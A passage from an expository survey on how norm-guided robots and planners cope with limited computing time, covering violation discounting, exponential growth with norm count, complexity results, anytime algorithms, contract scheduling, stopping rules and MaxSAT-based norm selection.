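These decisions look reasonable, but the last one depends on the discount factor, which has little to do with cleaning or phone calls. With a discount factor of 0.99, suspending the cleaning norm forever carries a total penalty of 100. With 0.999, the penalty would be 1,000, and the robot would vacuum up the glass despite the damage. A designer might choose between these values for technical reasons, but the choice would also determine whether any amount of dirt can justify damaging the robot once.

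The injury norm has a similar weakness. It is 200 times as heavy as the norm against damage, so a one-off risk of injury below about 0.5 per cent counts for less than certain damage to the robot. Many people might accept that trade if the damage were serious, but it is harder to accept when the risk continues. Suppose the glass lies where the human has only a 1 in 50,000 chance per step of treading on it. If the robot leaves it there for ever, the dirty floor counts for 100 and the expected injuries for 80. The total is less than the 200 for damage to the robot, so the robot leaves the glass, although the human will almost certainly tread on it one day. This takes 50,000 steps on average, and by then the discount has reduced the weight of the injury to practically nothing. Even a certain injury counts for less than immediate damage to the robot if it is 528 or more steps away.

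Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether future wrongs should count for less, and consider two alternatives. The robot could add up penalties without a discount over a fixed number of steps, but it would then ignore everything after the last step. It could also minimise its average penalty per step over an endless future, but then a temporary violation would not matter, because a single injury followed by endless good behaviour averages out to zero.

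The results also depend on what the basic facts mean. The robot cannot regain lost health, so "damaged" could reasonably stay true forever after the first accident. One encounter with broken glass would then carry a penalty of 200/(1 − 0.99) = 20,000. Kasenberg and Scheutz used a penalty of 200, so in their calculation "damaged" is true only at the moment the damage occurs.

Designers don't necessarily have to guess the weights. The companion paper describes an algorithm that learns them by watching someone who has the same norms. It adjusts the weights until the policy they produce resembles the observed behaviour, assuming that the person follows the norms optimally. Each adjustment changes the costs in the product model, and solving the model again every time would be slow, so the algorithm makes just one sweep of value iteration between adjustments. The researchers tried it on a grid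 of nine cells where the agent should stay in one cell and avoid another.

### Why each norm multiplies the work

Besides multiplying the number of states in the product model, each norm doubles the number of actions through its keep-or-suspend setting. With S world states, A ordinary actions and n norms whose automata have q states each, the planner has to consider

S · qⁿ · A · 2ⁿ = S · A · (2q)ⁿ

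pairs of a state and an action. The following figures are illustrative. They assume 200 world states, 5 actions and automata with 3 states, so that every additional norm multiplies the work by six. The last column assumes that three norms take one second and that the time grows in proportion to the number of pairs.

| Norms | State-action pairs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 216,000 | 1 second |
| 4 | 1,296,000 | 6 seconds |
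| 7 | 279,936,000 | about 22 minutes |
| 8 | 1,679,616,000 | about 2 hours 10 minutes |

This resembles the hours of computing that Kasenberg reported for seven or eight norms. His essay doesn't give the size of the environments or the speed of the computer, so the resemblance shows only that this kind of growth is enough to explain those hours.

Value iteration also has to go through all these pairs many times. Each sweep multiplies the largest possible error by γ, so with γ = 0.99 it takes 688 sweeps to make that error a thousand times smaller. For eight norms, this comes to more than a trillion updates. A discount factor closer to 1, which would make the robot give more weight to later outcomes, requires more sweeps.

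Real cases can have fewer or more combined states than the example. Automata for simple prohibitions have two states, which reduces the factor per norm from six to four, and the robot may be unable to reach some of the combined states. But 200 world states is a small number. With ten units of battery and ten of health, the cleaning scenarios allow up to 484 combinations of battery level, health level and the positions of robot and human, not counting messes. Complicated formulas can also have very large automata.

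Kasenberg and Scheutz state that the time and memory their method needs grow exponentially with the number of norms. Every norm doubles the number of actions, even if it is irrelevant to the situation, so this growth isn't limited to rare worst cases. They suggest that heuristics for picking out the relevant norms might help.

How much the delay matters depends on when the robot has to plan. If its norms and its model of the world stay the same, it can plan ahead and then act without delay. It cannot plan ahead for a new norm from its owner or for something that its model leaves out. Kasenberg and Scheutz assume that the robot knows the probability of every outcome of every action, and they admit that this is rarely true.

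### Is the problem itself hard?

A planner can be slow because its method is inefficient or because the problem has no fast method. Complexity results can help show which. Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, studied a simpler setting than the cleaning robot's, in which actions are deterministic and a single agent ranks classes of values lexicographically. Like Kasenberg and Scheutz, they write values as LTL formulas, but over finite sequences of events.

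Their example is a robot that delivers blood in a hospital and finds a person blocking its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air horn, which is annoying and, near the operating theatre, dangerous. Avoiding danger ranks first, avoiding annoyance second, and punctual delivery third, so the robot asks. For an urgent delivery, the designer can rank punctual delivery above avoiding annoyance, and the robot sounds the horn. Near the operating theatre, it still asks, because avoiding danger remains first.

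Grandi and colleagues determined the complexity of four questions that such an agent might have to answer:

| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Does every possible plan break at least one value? | PSPACE-complete |
| Is a given set of values satisfiable, with no room to add another? | PSPACE-complete |
| Is one given plan at least as good as another? | Polynomial time |
| Does a better plan of limited length exist? | PSPACE-complete |

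Comparing two plans is easy because the agent only has to simulate both, check each value against each simulation, and go down the ranking of values until the plans differ on one. This also lets it justify its choice quickly. If a nurse asks why the robot did not use the horn, the robot can name the value that decided between the two plans. In general, though, it can't quickly show that it didn't overlook a third, better plan. With five actions to choose from at each of twenty steps, there are about 95 trillion plans. Checking them one by one needs little memory but could take a very long time.

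Detecting a conflict is already hard when the agent has a single value. Grandi and colleagues proved this by taking an ordinary planning problem and making its goal the agent's only value. Adding more values does not move the problem into a higher complexity class. This is consistent with the growth in the cleaning robot's planner because the two results measure size differently. Kasenberg and Scheutz counted the states of the world, and for a fixed set of norms their method scales reasonably well as that number grows. Grandi and colleagues measured the length of the description of the world, and thirty true-or-false facts are enough to describe about a billion states. An agent can therefore face exponential growth both as its norms increase in number and as its picture of the world becomes more detailed.

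Even comparing two given plans is hard when other agents can also act. In *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*, Grandi, Lorini and Parker give the example of a childcare robot that hands out four toys to two children, Adam and Beth. At each step, the robot and each child can try to move one toy from any of the three to another, or do nothing, which gives each of them 25 options. During a two-step plan, the children could behave in 390,625 different ways. Comparing the robot's plans is PSPACE-complete, whether by their best possible outcomes or by their worst.

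The worst-case comparison doesn't help the robot if it starts with all the toys. Whatever it does, Adam could block its moves while Beth moves toys around in the worst possible way, so all its plans rank equally. Grandi, Lorini and Parker therefore also define when an agent would be to blame for breaking a value. If the robot takes a toy away from a child, nothing the children do can undo the violation, and the robot is to blame. If it leaves the children's toys alone, others may still break the rule, but the robot is not to blame for it. Blame therefore separates some of the tied plans, but using it saves no time, because deciding whether an agent would be to blame is also PSPACE-complete.

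### Rules, outcomes and the question asked

The difficulty of judging a plan morally depends on the ethical principle used. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, extended ethical principles for single actions to whole plans and studied how hard it is to judge plans by them. Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, summarise the group's 2020 follow-up article. Judging a plan by deontological principles, which concern the actions themselves or the goal, takes time proportional to the size of the input, while judging it by utilitarianism, which looks for the best outcome, is PSPACE-complete.

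The gap exists because an agent can check a plan against a list of forbidden actions by going through the plan once, but to call it the best plan available, the agent has to rule out every better one. The fast result applies only when the agent is judging a plan it has already been given. If it needs a plan that reaches its goal without any forbidden action, it still has to search for one, which is again a planning problem.

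Stenseke and Balkenius also cite a 2005 analysis by C. J. Reynolds, in which both kinds of ethics need exponential time in the worst case. They describe this as conflicting with the Freiburg group's results, but the two analyses concern different tasks. Reynolds analysed how hard it is to evaluate actions, while the Freiburg group analysed how hard it is to evaluate finished plans. It makes little sense to call a moral theory fast or slow without specifying the question the agent has to answer with it.

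Stenseke later examined a much wider range of tasks, drawn from consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, which focuses on an agent's character. He found tractability problems in every category. They arise from the number of possible plans, causal and probabilistic reasoning, changing or partly observable surroundings, other agents' strategies, logic and learning. Some of the tasks are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case, however long it runs.

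At the survey's salad bar, someone can avoid exponential growth by judging each ingredient separately. A thousand ingredients then need only a thousand judgments, but the person may end up with sun-dried tomatoes on pineapple. An agent that checks its norms one at a time also saves work, but it can miss a conflict between them.

### An experiment on the cost of rules

Stenseke and Balkenius tested in a 2022 experiment how much time rules can save. They created ten situations, each with several possible actions, and gave every action a random moral value between −40 and +40. An agent could discover these values only by trying the actions. It made 300 decisions, and the researchers counted the steps its algorithm needed for each one. They compared three algorithms:

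- The exploring algorithm tries every action in a situation. After that, it compares all the recorded values each time and takes the best action.
- The satisficing algorithm repeats the first action it finds with a positive value.
- The hybrid algorithm explores in the same way as the first, but once it has found the best action, it stores a rule of the form "in situation X, do Y" and follows the rule from then on.

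All three algorithms stabilized after about a hundred decisions. The satisficing algorithm was much faster than the exploring one but ended up with merely acceptable actions. The hybrid found the best actions and used a twentieth of the exploring algorithm's resources.

This is good evidence that reusing a stored moral decision can take much less effort than working it out again. It is weaker evidence about rule-based and outcome-based ethics in general, because none of the three algorithms started with rules. The hybrid's rules are stored results of an outcome-based search, which the agent first had to complete by performing every action, including the worst ones. Stenseke and Balkenius consider this sensible only if no action is disastrous. The same ten situations also recurred with the same values, and in a new situation the stored rules would have saved nothing. The factor of twenty also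 depends on the number of actions in a situation, since a rule saves more when there are more actions to compare.

The cleaning robot's planner similarly does the slow calculation once and then looks up what to do, so it is fast in the situations that calculation covered.

### Worst cases and typical running times

Slow instances of a PSPACE-complete problem may be rare or common. Ordinary planning is also PSPACE-complete, and people use planning software every day.

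Stenseke and Balkenius raise a related doubt about their own approach. A self-driving car with specialised sensors and extensive training might decide whom to protect in a collision with hardly any computation at the time, because most of the computation would have been done in training. How hard it is to act morally may then depend so much on how the system is built that no general result is possible.

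For an agent with a deadline, however, typical times can be misleading too. Suppose an agent takes a tenth of a second in 999 cases out of a thousand and an hour in the remaining one. Its average is under four seconds, but in that one case it will miss almost any deadline. If the slow cases are also the unfamiliar ones, the agent will fail when it most needs to reason because it has no stored policy or rule to fall back on.

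There is little direct evidence about how often this would happen. Kasenberg's remark about hours of computing is an informal report on one program, and Stenseke and Balkenius counted steps in a simulation with ten situations. Grandi and colleagues had not yet implemented their framework when they published the complexity results. They expected that in practice an agent often could not guarantee a plan that no other plan beats, and they called for faster algorithms that guarantee at least some degree of approximation to one.

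## How anytime algorithms trade time for quality, and when they should stop

An agent that runs out of time in the middle of an exact search usually has nothing to act on. In *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, Dean and Boddy (1988) proposed what they called an anytime algorithm, which returns some answer whenever it is stopped and whose answers improve with time in a well-behaved way. Their example is a robot that has to classify objects before they reach the end of a conveyor belt. The objects arrive at irregular intervals from behind a partition, and the longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to be right. A program that always takes two seconds has no answer for an object that passes in one, and it can't use the extra time when it has ten.

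Eric Horvitz developed a similar idea in the same period and called it flexible computation. He weighed the time an agent spends reasoning against the resulting improvement in its decision.

An exact algorithm can meet part of Dean and Boddy's definition simply by returning a default answer until it finishes. *You Only Look Once at Anytime (AnytimeYOLO)* (2025), which applies the anytime idea to neural networks that detect objects in images, calls this the trivial anytime model. Its answer doesn't improve until the end, and the hard part of designing an anytime algorithm is making the early answers good.

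### Seven desirable properties

*Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) lists seven properties that an anytime algorithm should have. Grandi and colleagues' hospital robot, which is blocked by a person while delivering blood, can illustrate them. Suppose the robot scores plans by violation cost, and its planner first suggests sounding the horn, then taking a long detour, then asking the person to move.

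| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable quality | It is possible to determine exactly how good an answer is | Engineers let the planner finish and compare the detour with the best plan |
| Recognisable quality | The agent can determine this quickly during the run | The robot knows at once how good the detour is |
| Monotonicity | Answers never get worse with more time | The robot keeps the detour until it finds a better plan |
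| Consistency | The same amount of time gives similar quality from run to run | Two seconds of planning are about as useful in one corridor as in another |
| Diminishing returns | The largest improvements come early | The robot rules out dangerous plans first and later saves a few seconds of delay |
| Interruptibility | The algorithm can stop at any moment and give an answer | The delivery becomes urgent, and the robot sets off on the detour |
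| Preemptability | The algorithm can pause and resume with little loss | The robot answers a nurse's question and goes on planning where it left off |

Recognisable quality makes monotonicity easy to guarantee, since the agent can keep the best answer so far. But recognisable quality is hard to achieve for norm-guided decisions. The robot may be able to add up the detour's violation cost instantly and still not know whether a much better plan exists. If chance affects the outcome, it may not know the exact violation cost of its own plan either.

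Consistency is also difficult for agents that reason from explicit knowledge. Mouaddib and Zilberstein reported in *Knowledge-Based Anytime Computation* (1995) that earlier attempts to build anytime versions of such systems had failed to produce predictable improvement. They proposed a hierarchy of reasoning units that gradually refines the decision. An agent with ranked norms could work similarly, first considering only the most important norms and adding the others as time allows.

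The Swedish computer scientist Magnus Boman applied these ideas to norms in 1997. The abstract of his paper describes an anytime algorithm for agents that act under uncertainty and are constrained by norms. The algorithm supervises the agent's existing decision procedures. The abstract describes it as consistent, interruptible and preemptable, with measurable quality and diminishing returns. These are five of Zilberstein's seven properties, and the abstract doesn't mention the other two, recognisable quality and monotonicity. It also doesn't give the algorithm's steps or any test results, so it isn't evidence that the idea works.

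Boman's related 1999 article treats norms as constraints on a module that advises the agents, so the module never suggests an action that violates a norm. If this rule is applied literally, the module can't suggest anything when norms conflict and every available action violates one of them. An anytime algorithm for these cases has to rank violations as well as exclude them.

### Performance profiles

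A performance profile describes how good an algorithm's answer is expected to be after a given amount of computing time. Designers usually build one by running the algorithm on many practice problems. The hospital robot's planner, for example, might reach an average violation penalty of 100 after one second, 40 after two, 25 after three and 20 after four.

The average cost doesn't show how likely a very bad plan is. If the cost after two seconds is 20 in nine cases out of ten and 220 in the tenth, the average is also 40, but the robot has a one-in-ten chance of acting on a terrible plan. A more informative profile therefore gives the probability of each level of quality at each time. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) recommends measuring the variation between runs and testing on problems the designers did not use for tuning. Without such tests, the profile may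 be accurate only for the situations the designers had in mind.

Dean and Boddy distinguished profiles by shape. In the one-shot case, quality stays at zero until a fixed time and then jumps to its final level, as with an ordinary exact algorithm. In other cases, quality rises steadily, with or without a limit, or rises quickly at first and then more slowly. Dean and Boddy found one-shot procedures satisfactory when the available time hardly varies, because a designer can then build a procedure to fit that time.

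Moral quasi-dilemmas are likely to produce sudden jumps in plan quality. In Kasenberg and colleagues' train example, the agent may simulate pulling many levers without improving on its plan to divert the train towards one worker. If it then discovers a lever that stops the train, the number of deaths falls from one to zero in a single step. Until then, the agent can't tell from its lack of progress whether it faces a quasi-dilemma or a true dilemma, in which no further search would help.

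Profiles are also useful when an agent has several decisions to make with one processor. Suppose the robot has two seconds to decide how to get past the person, and four to decide what to do about a spill further on. These invented figures show how much each second of thought would reduce the violation cost:

| Decision | First second | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, due in 2 seconds | 30 | 25 | too late | too late |
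| Spill, due in 4 seconds | 50 | 40 | 5 | 5 |

If the robot always works on whatever gains most at the moment, it spends the first two seconds on the spill. By then it is too late to think about the person, and the last two seconds on the spill gain only 5 each, for a total of 100. Dean and Boddy's method works backwards from the last deadline. It assigns the last two seconds to the spill, the only task that can still use them, for a gain of 90. It then assigns the first two seconds to the person, where they gain 30 and 25, because a third second on the spill would gain only 5. This brings the total to 145.

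This method is optimal, up to the size of the time slices, if every profile has diminishing returns and the gains add up. With norms, the second condition can fail. For example, a detour around the person might also avoid the spill, in which case the robot should consider the two decisions together.

### Making a contract algorithm interruptible

Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner could become a contract algorithm if it used a time allowance set in advance to choose how many norms to include. In the earlier illustration, three norms took one second and each further norm multiplied the time by six. With an allowance of ten seconds, the planner would include four norms and finish after six seconds. If someone interrupted it after five seconds, it would have no plan, although planning with only three norms would have produced one after one second.

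Stuart Russell and Zilberstein found a way to turn any contract algorithm into an interruptible one. The agent runs the contract algorithm repeatedly, doubles the time allowance each time, and keeps the answer from the last completed run. With runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, the fourth run ends at second 15. If an interruption comes just before then, the agent must use the answer from the 4-second run. If the agent had known the deadline, it could have spent nearly all 15 seconds on a single run.

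| Length of current run | Run ends at | Answer available just before the end | Time passed ÷ length of last completed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | second 1 | none | undefined |
| 2 seconds | second 3 | from 1 second | 3 |
| 4 seconds | second 7 | from 2 seconds | 3.5 |
| 8 seconds | second 15 | from 4 seconds | 3.75 |
| 16 seconds | second 31 | from 8 seconds | 3.875 |

In general, a run of 2ⁿ seconds ends at second 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1, and the run before it lasted 2ⁿ⁻¹ seconds. The ratio in the last column is therefore 4 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which approaches 4 but never reaches it. The limit of the worst case is called the acceleration ratio. Angelopoulos and Kamali (2020) explain in *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* that it measures how much faster a computer would have to be to make up for not knowing the deadline. An interruption just after a run ends is much less harmful. At second 15, for example,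 the agent has an 8-second answer, and the ratio is below 2.

Doubling the length of each run is the best choice. If each run is *a* times as long as the one before, the acceleration ratio is *a*²/(*a* − 1), which has its minimum of 4 at *a* = 2. The ratio is 4.5 at both *a* = 1.5, because the agent spends too much time on short runs, and *a* = 3, because it may have to wait too long for a new answer. *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving* (2018) credits Zilberstein and his co-workers with the proof that no schedule of any kind does better on a single problem with one processor.

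Cutting an algorithm's time to a quarter need not cut its quality to a quarter. In the planner that includes more norms when it has more time, each norm multiplies the time by six, so this cut means dropping at most one norm. The loss is modest if that norm concerns punctuality, and designers can ensure that only a minor norm is dropped by having the planner add the most important norms first. But an algorithm whose profile has a jump may produce nothing at all in a quarter of the time.

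The construction also leaves the agent without an answer until the first run ends. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) notes that no schedule has a bounded acceleration ratio if the interruption can come arbitrarily early. An agent that might have to act within the first second needs a default action.

Agents often have some idea of when they will have to act. Angelopoulos and Kamali studied how an agent can use a prediction of the interruption without relying on it completely. Suppose a robot expects to be interrupted at second 15. If it triples the length of each run, it can choose runs of about 0.4, 1.1, 3.3 and 10 seconds, which end just before second 15. If the prediction is right, it has the answer from the 10-second run and a ratio of 1.5. With doubling, it could guarantee a ratio no better than 2 at that moment. However, tripling raises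 the worst-case ratio from 4 to 4.5.

A tiny error in the prediction can bring about this worst case. If the interruption comes at 14.7 seconds, the last run is unfinished, and the robot has only the answer from the 3.3-second run. Angelopoulos and Kamali therefore add a buffer. A robot that aims to finish 10 per cent early completes a 9-second run at second 13.5, so its ratio at second 15 rises to about 1.67, but it can handle an interruption up to 1.5 seconds early. A larger buffer protects against larger errors but gives a worse answer when the prediction is right, and they prove that an agent cannot avoid this trade-off. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024) extends the approach to agents that have a probability distribution over the time of the interruption.

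### When more thinking is no longer worth it

An agent may also have to interrupt itself. In the hospital, nothing forces the robot to act after three seconds, but the blood gets later while it thinks. Towards Data Science's *When should a robot stop thinking and starting acting?* describes the usual way to handle this, which is to subtract a cost of time from the value of the answer. With violation costs, the agent adds the two and looks for the lowest total. Suppose each second of delay costs 10:

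| Thinking time | Violation cost of the plan | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| 2 seconds | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 3 seconds | 25 | 30 | 55 |
| 4 seconds | 20 | 40 | 60 |

The robot should stop after three seconds. The third second reduces the violation cost by 15 and adds a delay penalty of 10, so it is worth taking. A fourth second would still improve the plan, but only by 5, which is less than the penalty for the added delay.

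The result depends on the penalty for each second of delay. If the penalty is 20, the robot should stop after two seconds, and if it is 4, after four. Lateness breaks a norm here, so setting the penalty means deciding how much punctuality matters compared with the other norms the plan might violate. The penalty per second can also vary over time. In the runaway train case, thinking carries no penalty until the last moment the agent can throw the switch, so the calculation leads to the same recommendation as Kasenberg and colleagues'.

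Russell and Eric Wefald made this comparison for each step of reasoning. They defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the agent's decision, minus the loss caused by the delay, so a computation has value only if it might change what the agent does. If asking the person to move is better than taking the detour, whether the detour takes five minutes or ten, the agent has no reason to work out how long the detour takes.

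An agent can simplify the comparison by looking only one step ahead and stopping when the next step's expected improvement is smaller than the penalty for the extra delay. This rule is optimal if each step improves the result less than the one before and the delay penalty per step doesn't fall. It fails if a large improvement follows a period of little progress. Suppose the violation penalties after one, two, three and four seconds are 100, 40, 38 and 5, and each second of delay adds 10. After two seconds, the next step would reduce the violation penalty by only 2, so the agent stops with a total of 60. If it had continued for four seconds, the total would have been 45. Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2024) observe in *Stop! Planner Time* that real algorithms rarely show smoothly diminishing returns. In motion planning, for example, quality may change abruptly when the planner discovers a route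 on the other side of an obstacle.

Eric Hansen and Zilberstein addressed this in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (2001). They used profiles that give the probability of each future quality, given the quality so far, and worked out the stopping rule backwards by dynamic programming. Written for violation costs, the central equation is

V(q, t) = min { q, c + Σ P(q′ | q, t) · V(q′, t + 1) }

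Here q is the violation cost of the current plan, t is the time already spent, and c is the cost of another second. The agent either stops and accepts q, or continues for another second, which adds c and changes the violation cost to q′ with probability P, given by the profile. At the last possible moment, V equals q.

In the example with the flat stretch, the agent must accept 5 after four seconds. After three seconds, continuing gives a total of 10 + 5 = 15, less than the 38 for stopping. After two, continuing gives 10 + 15 = 25, less than the 40 for stopping. The agent therefore continues through the flat stretch, because its profile shows that improvement is likely. When the outcome is uncertain, the same equation can lead an agent with a poor plan to continue and an agent with a good plan to stop at the same second.

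Hansen and Zilberstein also considered the time it takes to check a solution's quality during the run. For example, simulating a plan to find out how often it would injure someone takes time that the agent could spend improving the plan. Their framework can therefore schedule when to check as well as when to stop.

Budd and colleagues removed the assumption that the agent knows the quality of its current plan. This brings the method closer to norm-guided planning, because they work with Markov decision processes, for which many planners only estimate how good their current policy is. Their controller observes indirect signs of progress, such as the number of simulated trials so far and the planner's own estimates. It also observes facts about the problem, such as a car's top speed and its probability of failing to accelerate in a simulated race. At each step, the controller either lets the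 planner continue, possibly with different settings, or has the agent act. It learns from many training problems, for which the researchers estimate the true cost of each chosen policy by running it repeatedly in simulation.

The method worked in two test domains. It requires the losses from planning and from acting to be measured in the same unit, which is easy for a robot designed to save time or battery power. An agent with norms has such a unit only if its designers are willing to say how many seconds of delay are as bad as a given violation.

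### Reasoning about how long to reason

Applying a stopping rule also takes computation time. An agent could ask whether it is worth working out when to stop, and then whether that question is worth asking. If it tries to justify every level of reasoning before starting that level, it never gets to the original decision.

One reply is to make reasoning about how long to think so quick that the agent can ignore the time it takes. Dean and Boddy did not count the time spent allocating thinking time, because their method is simple and the number of expected events is small. Looking only one step ahead also keeps this reasoning short. Budd and colleagues describe approximation as unavoidable in practice, because exact reasoning about when to stop is harder than the planning problem itself. They also point out that spending more time deciding whether to think than thinking makes no sense.

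The other common reply is to do the reasoning in advance. Designers can calculate or train a stopping rule before deploying the agent, as Budd and colleagues did, and the agent then only has to look up or evaluate the result. This stops the regress because the agent follows the rule without reasoning about whether to follow it. People still have to determine whether the rule is good, but they can do that in the laboratory, without the agent's deadline.

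The second reply depends on the training cases resembling those the agent will meet. A rule that minimises the average total loss may stop too early in a rare case with much higher stakes, especially if the controller's observations don't distinguish it from routine cases. Designers can include such cases in the training only if they anticipate them. For moral decisions, they may also want a rule that limits the worst outcomes, even if the average outcome is somewhat poorer.

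### Stopping rules for language models

Several papers from 2026 apply these ideas to large language models, which can reason in text for a variable length of time before they answer. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) uses two signals of a model's confidence, its "feeling of knowing" before it tries a problem and its judgment of the answer afterwards. A controller stops if the second signal is strong, spends the whole budget if both are weak, and may order one more attempt in intermediate cases. Removing either signal made the controller use computing time less efficiently. The method works only with models whose confidence is informative, and the researchers tested it on benchmark problems, not on agents that act over long periods.

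*MetaCtrl* (2026) uses a controller that intervenes while a model is reasoning. In tests with twelve combinations of model and benchmark, the controller let the model continue in 62 to 87 per cent of its decisions and stopped it in 1.5 to 7.8 per cent. It shortened the current stretch of reasoning more often than it stopped the model. Neither the difficulty of the task nor the length of the reasoning alone explained how often the controller intervened, so a fixed time limit based on them would not have reproduced its behaviour.

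*CoT2-Meta* (2026) adds the option of giving no answer. Its controller can also extend, drop or repair a line of reasoning, or stop and accept it. If confidence remains below a set threshold, the system can pass the problem to a fallback procedure. An agent with norms could likewise switch to a default action when none of its plans looks acceptable.

These results show that signals from an unfinished computation can help in deciding whether to continue. But the systems estimate whether an answer is correct, on problems that mostly have a correct answer. An agent in a norm conflict needs to estimate whether another second of computation is likely to produce a less serious violation. Strong evidence that its current plan breaks a norm may give no indication of whether a better plan exists.

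### What counts as a better moral answer

All these methods assume that the agent can measure how good an answer is. For an agent that adds up weighted violations, the obvious measure is the difference between its plan's total and the lowest possible total. This is useful for testing an algorithm on small problems that an exact method can solve. During a real decision, the agent usually doesn't know the lowest possible total, since finding it would require solving the problem exactly.

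The agent may still be able to prove that its current plan is close to the best one. Suppose it solves an easier version of its problem that leaves out some of the norms, and finds a minimum penalty of 18. Restoring those norms can only add violations, so every plan for the full problem has a penalty of at least 18. If the current plan has a penalty of 25, the best plan can improve on it by at most 7. If each second of delay adds a penalty of 10, the agent can be certain that it should stop, even without a performance profile, because another second of searching would add more than the best plan could save.

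A bound expressed as a ratio works less well. The least possible cost in a quasi-dilemma is zero, so only a plan with zero cost meets a bound such as "at most twice the least possible cost".

Both the gap and the bound depend on the weights, and they can conceal which norm a plan breaks. Suppose the hospital robot has weights of 30 for causing danger, 10 for causing annoyance and 5 for each minute of delay:

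| Plan | Norms broken | Violation cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the person to move | punctuality, by 1 minute | 5 | 0 |
| Take the detour | punctuality, by 8 minutes | 40 | 35 |
| Sound the horn near the operating theatre | danger and annoyance | 40 | 35 |

The last two plans are equally far from the best one, but the ranking that Grandi and colleagues used places them far apart, because the horn breaks the most important norm and the detour breaks only the least important one. If the detour took nine minutes, its cost would be 45. An anytime algorithm that had already found the detour would then replace it with the horn, and the performance profile would show the change as an improvement.

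An agent with ranked norms can instead measure a plan by the highest-ranked norm it breaks. But this measure gives one-minute and eight-minute delays the same score, so an agent that uses it alone has no reason to keep searching once it has found the detour. The agent does better with the full lexicographic ranking.

A strict ranking also causes a problem for stopping rules. If delay breaks only the lowest norm, the agent has to keep searching as long as its plan breaks a higher norm and a better one might exist, because no amount of delay can outweigh even a tiny chance of preventing the higher violation. If delay threatens the highest norm, as with the pedestrian, even a small increase in that danger outweighs any improvement in the rest of the plan. In both cases, the agent cannot balance delay against improvement as it does in the table, where the best time is three seconds. The designer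 has to impose a time limit from outside or allow some trade-off between the norms.

Single scores cause related problems in ordinary optimisation. *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* (2026) notes that equal-looking improvements can require very different amounts of effort, and that reducing a whole run to one number hides how an algorithm trades time for quality. One alternative it discusses is to estimate the probability that an algorithm has reached a given quality by a given time. This method can be adapted to ranked norms without weights. Designers could measure how likely the hospital robot is to have found a plan that breaks no norm ranked above punctuality after one, two or three seconds. If the probability is 90 per cent after two seconds and 91 per cent after three, they still have to decide whether one more case in a hundred justifies the extra second, but they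 don't first have to agree on a numerical weight for danger.

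## Search methods that improve a norm-guided decision over time

A rule for when to stop thinking is useful only if the agent has a plan to act on when it stops. Some search methods find a complete plan early and then replace it with better ones. Others have no usable plan until the end, although along the way they may prove a limit on how good any plan can be, which also helps an agent with a deadline.

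Researchers have tested these methods mostly outside ethics, on traffic rules, factory schedules and planning competitions, where breaking a rule brings a penalty but doesn't necessarily wrong anyone. Two of the planners below come closer to moral norms. One advises rescue workers after an earthquake, and the other decides whether a man may steal insulin to save his life.

### Choosing which norms to keep

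A hospital robot has to bring a patient some medicine at night. It has four norms, each with a weight:

- lock the medicine cabinet: 6
- deliver the medicine at once: 5
- make no noise on the ward: 4
- keep the ward door closed: 3

The quick route leads through the ward, so delivering at once means opening the door and making noise. The robot can lock the cabinet in any case. Its task is to minimize the total weight of the norms it breaks.

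Computer scientists call this kind of problem weighted maximum satisfiability, or MaxSAT. Its input is a set of hard formulas, which every answer must satisfy, and soft formulas, which an answer may break for a penalty. Here the hard formulas describe what is possible (deliver → noise, and deliver → door open), and the four norms are the soft formulas.

Branch and bound decides about one norm at a time and keeps a running total of the weight lost. Later decisions can only add to this total, so the method abandons a line of search as soon as its total reaches that of the best complete answer found so far.

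| Step | Decisions | Weight lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lock the cabinet, deliver at once | 4 + 3 = 7 | First complete answer |
| 2 | Lock the cabinet, deliver later | at least 5 | Below 7, so the search goes on |
| 3 | As in step 2, with no noise and the door closed | 5 | New best answer |
| 4 | As in step 2, but with noise or an open door | at least 8 | Abandoned |
| 5 | Leave the cabinet unlocked | at least 6 | Abandoned |

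Four norms can be kept or broken in 16 combinations, and step 5 rules out eight of them at once. If someone interrupts the robot after step 1, it delivers the medicine immediately and wakes the ward, for a penalty of 7. It can also bound its error at that point. Every remaining answer either delays the delivery, for a penalty of at least 5, or leaves the cabinet unlocked, for a penalty of at least 6, so the best answer can lower the penalty by at most 2.

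Other MaxSAT solvers start by assuming that the robot can keep every norm, so the minimum total weight of broken norms is 0. They raise this minimum whenever they find a group of norms that the robot cannot keep together. The robot cannot both deliver at once and be quiet, so the minimum rises to 4, the smaller of the two weights. Taking 4 off both weights leaves 1 for the delivery. The delivery also conflicts with the closed door, so the minimum rises by another 1, to 5. This is the true optimum, and the solver reaches it in two steps without examining any complete answer. In its pure form, however, the method produces no answer until it finishes, so an interrupted robot would have only the minimum found so far.

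MaxSAT is NP-hard, and on large problems either method may need exponential time to prove that an answer is the best, though good answers often come much earlier. The MaxSAT Evaluation, an annual solver competition, has an anytime track that gives solvers 60 or 300 seconds and scores them on how close their answers come to the best known. Those limits would suit planning a hospital's night shift, but they are far too long for a driver with a pedestrian ahead.

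### Choosing between whole plans

The four-norm example leaves out the order and duration of actions. Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017) included both in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*. They used answer-set programming, in which a programmer describes a problem as logical rules and a solver returns "answer sets" that satisfy them. Here each answer set is one possible plan.

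The agent receives a description of the initial situation, a list of actions with their durations, goals with values, and norms with penalties. A norm says that after one action the agent must, or must not, carry out another within a certain time. The best plan is the one with the highest value of

goals achieved − penalties for broken norms.

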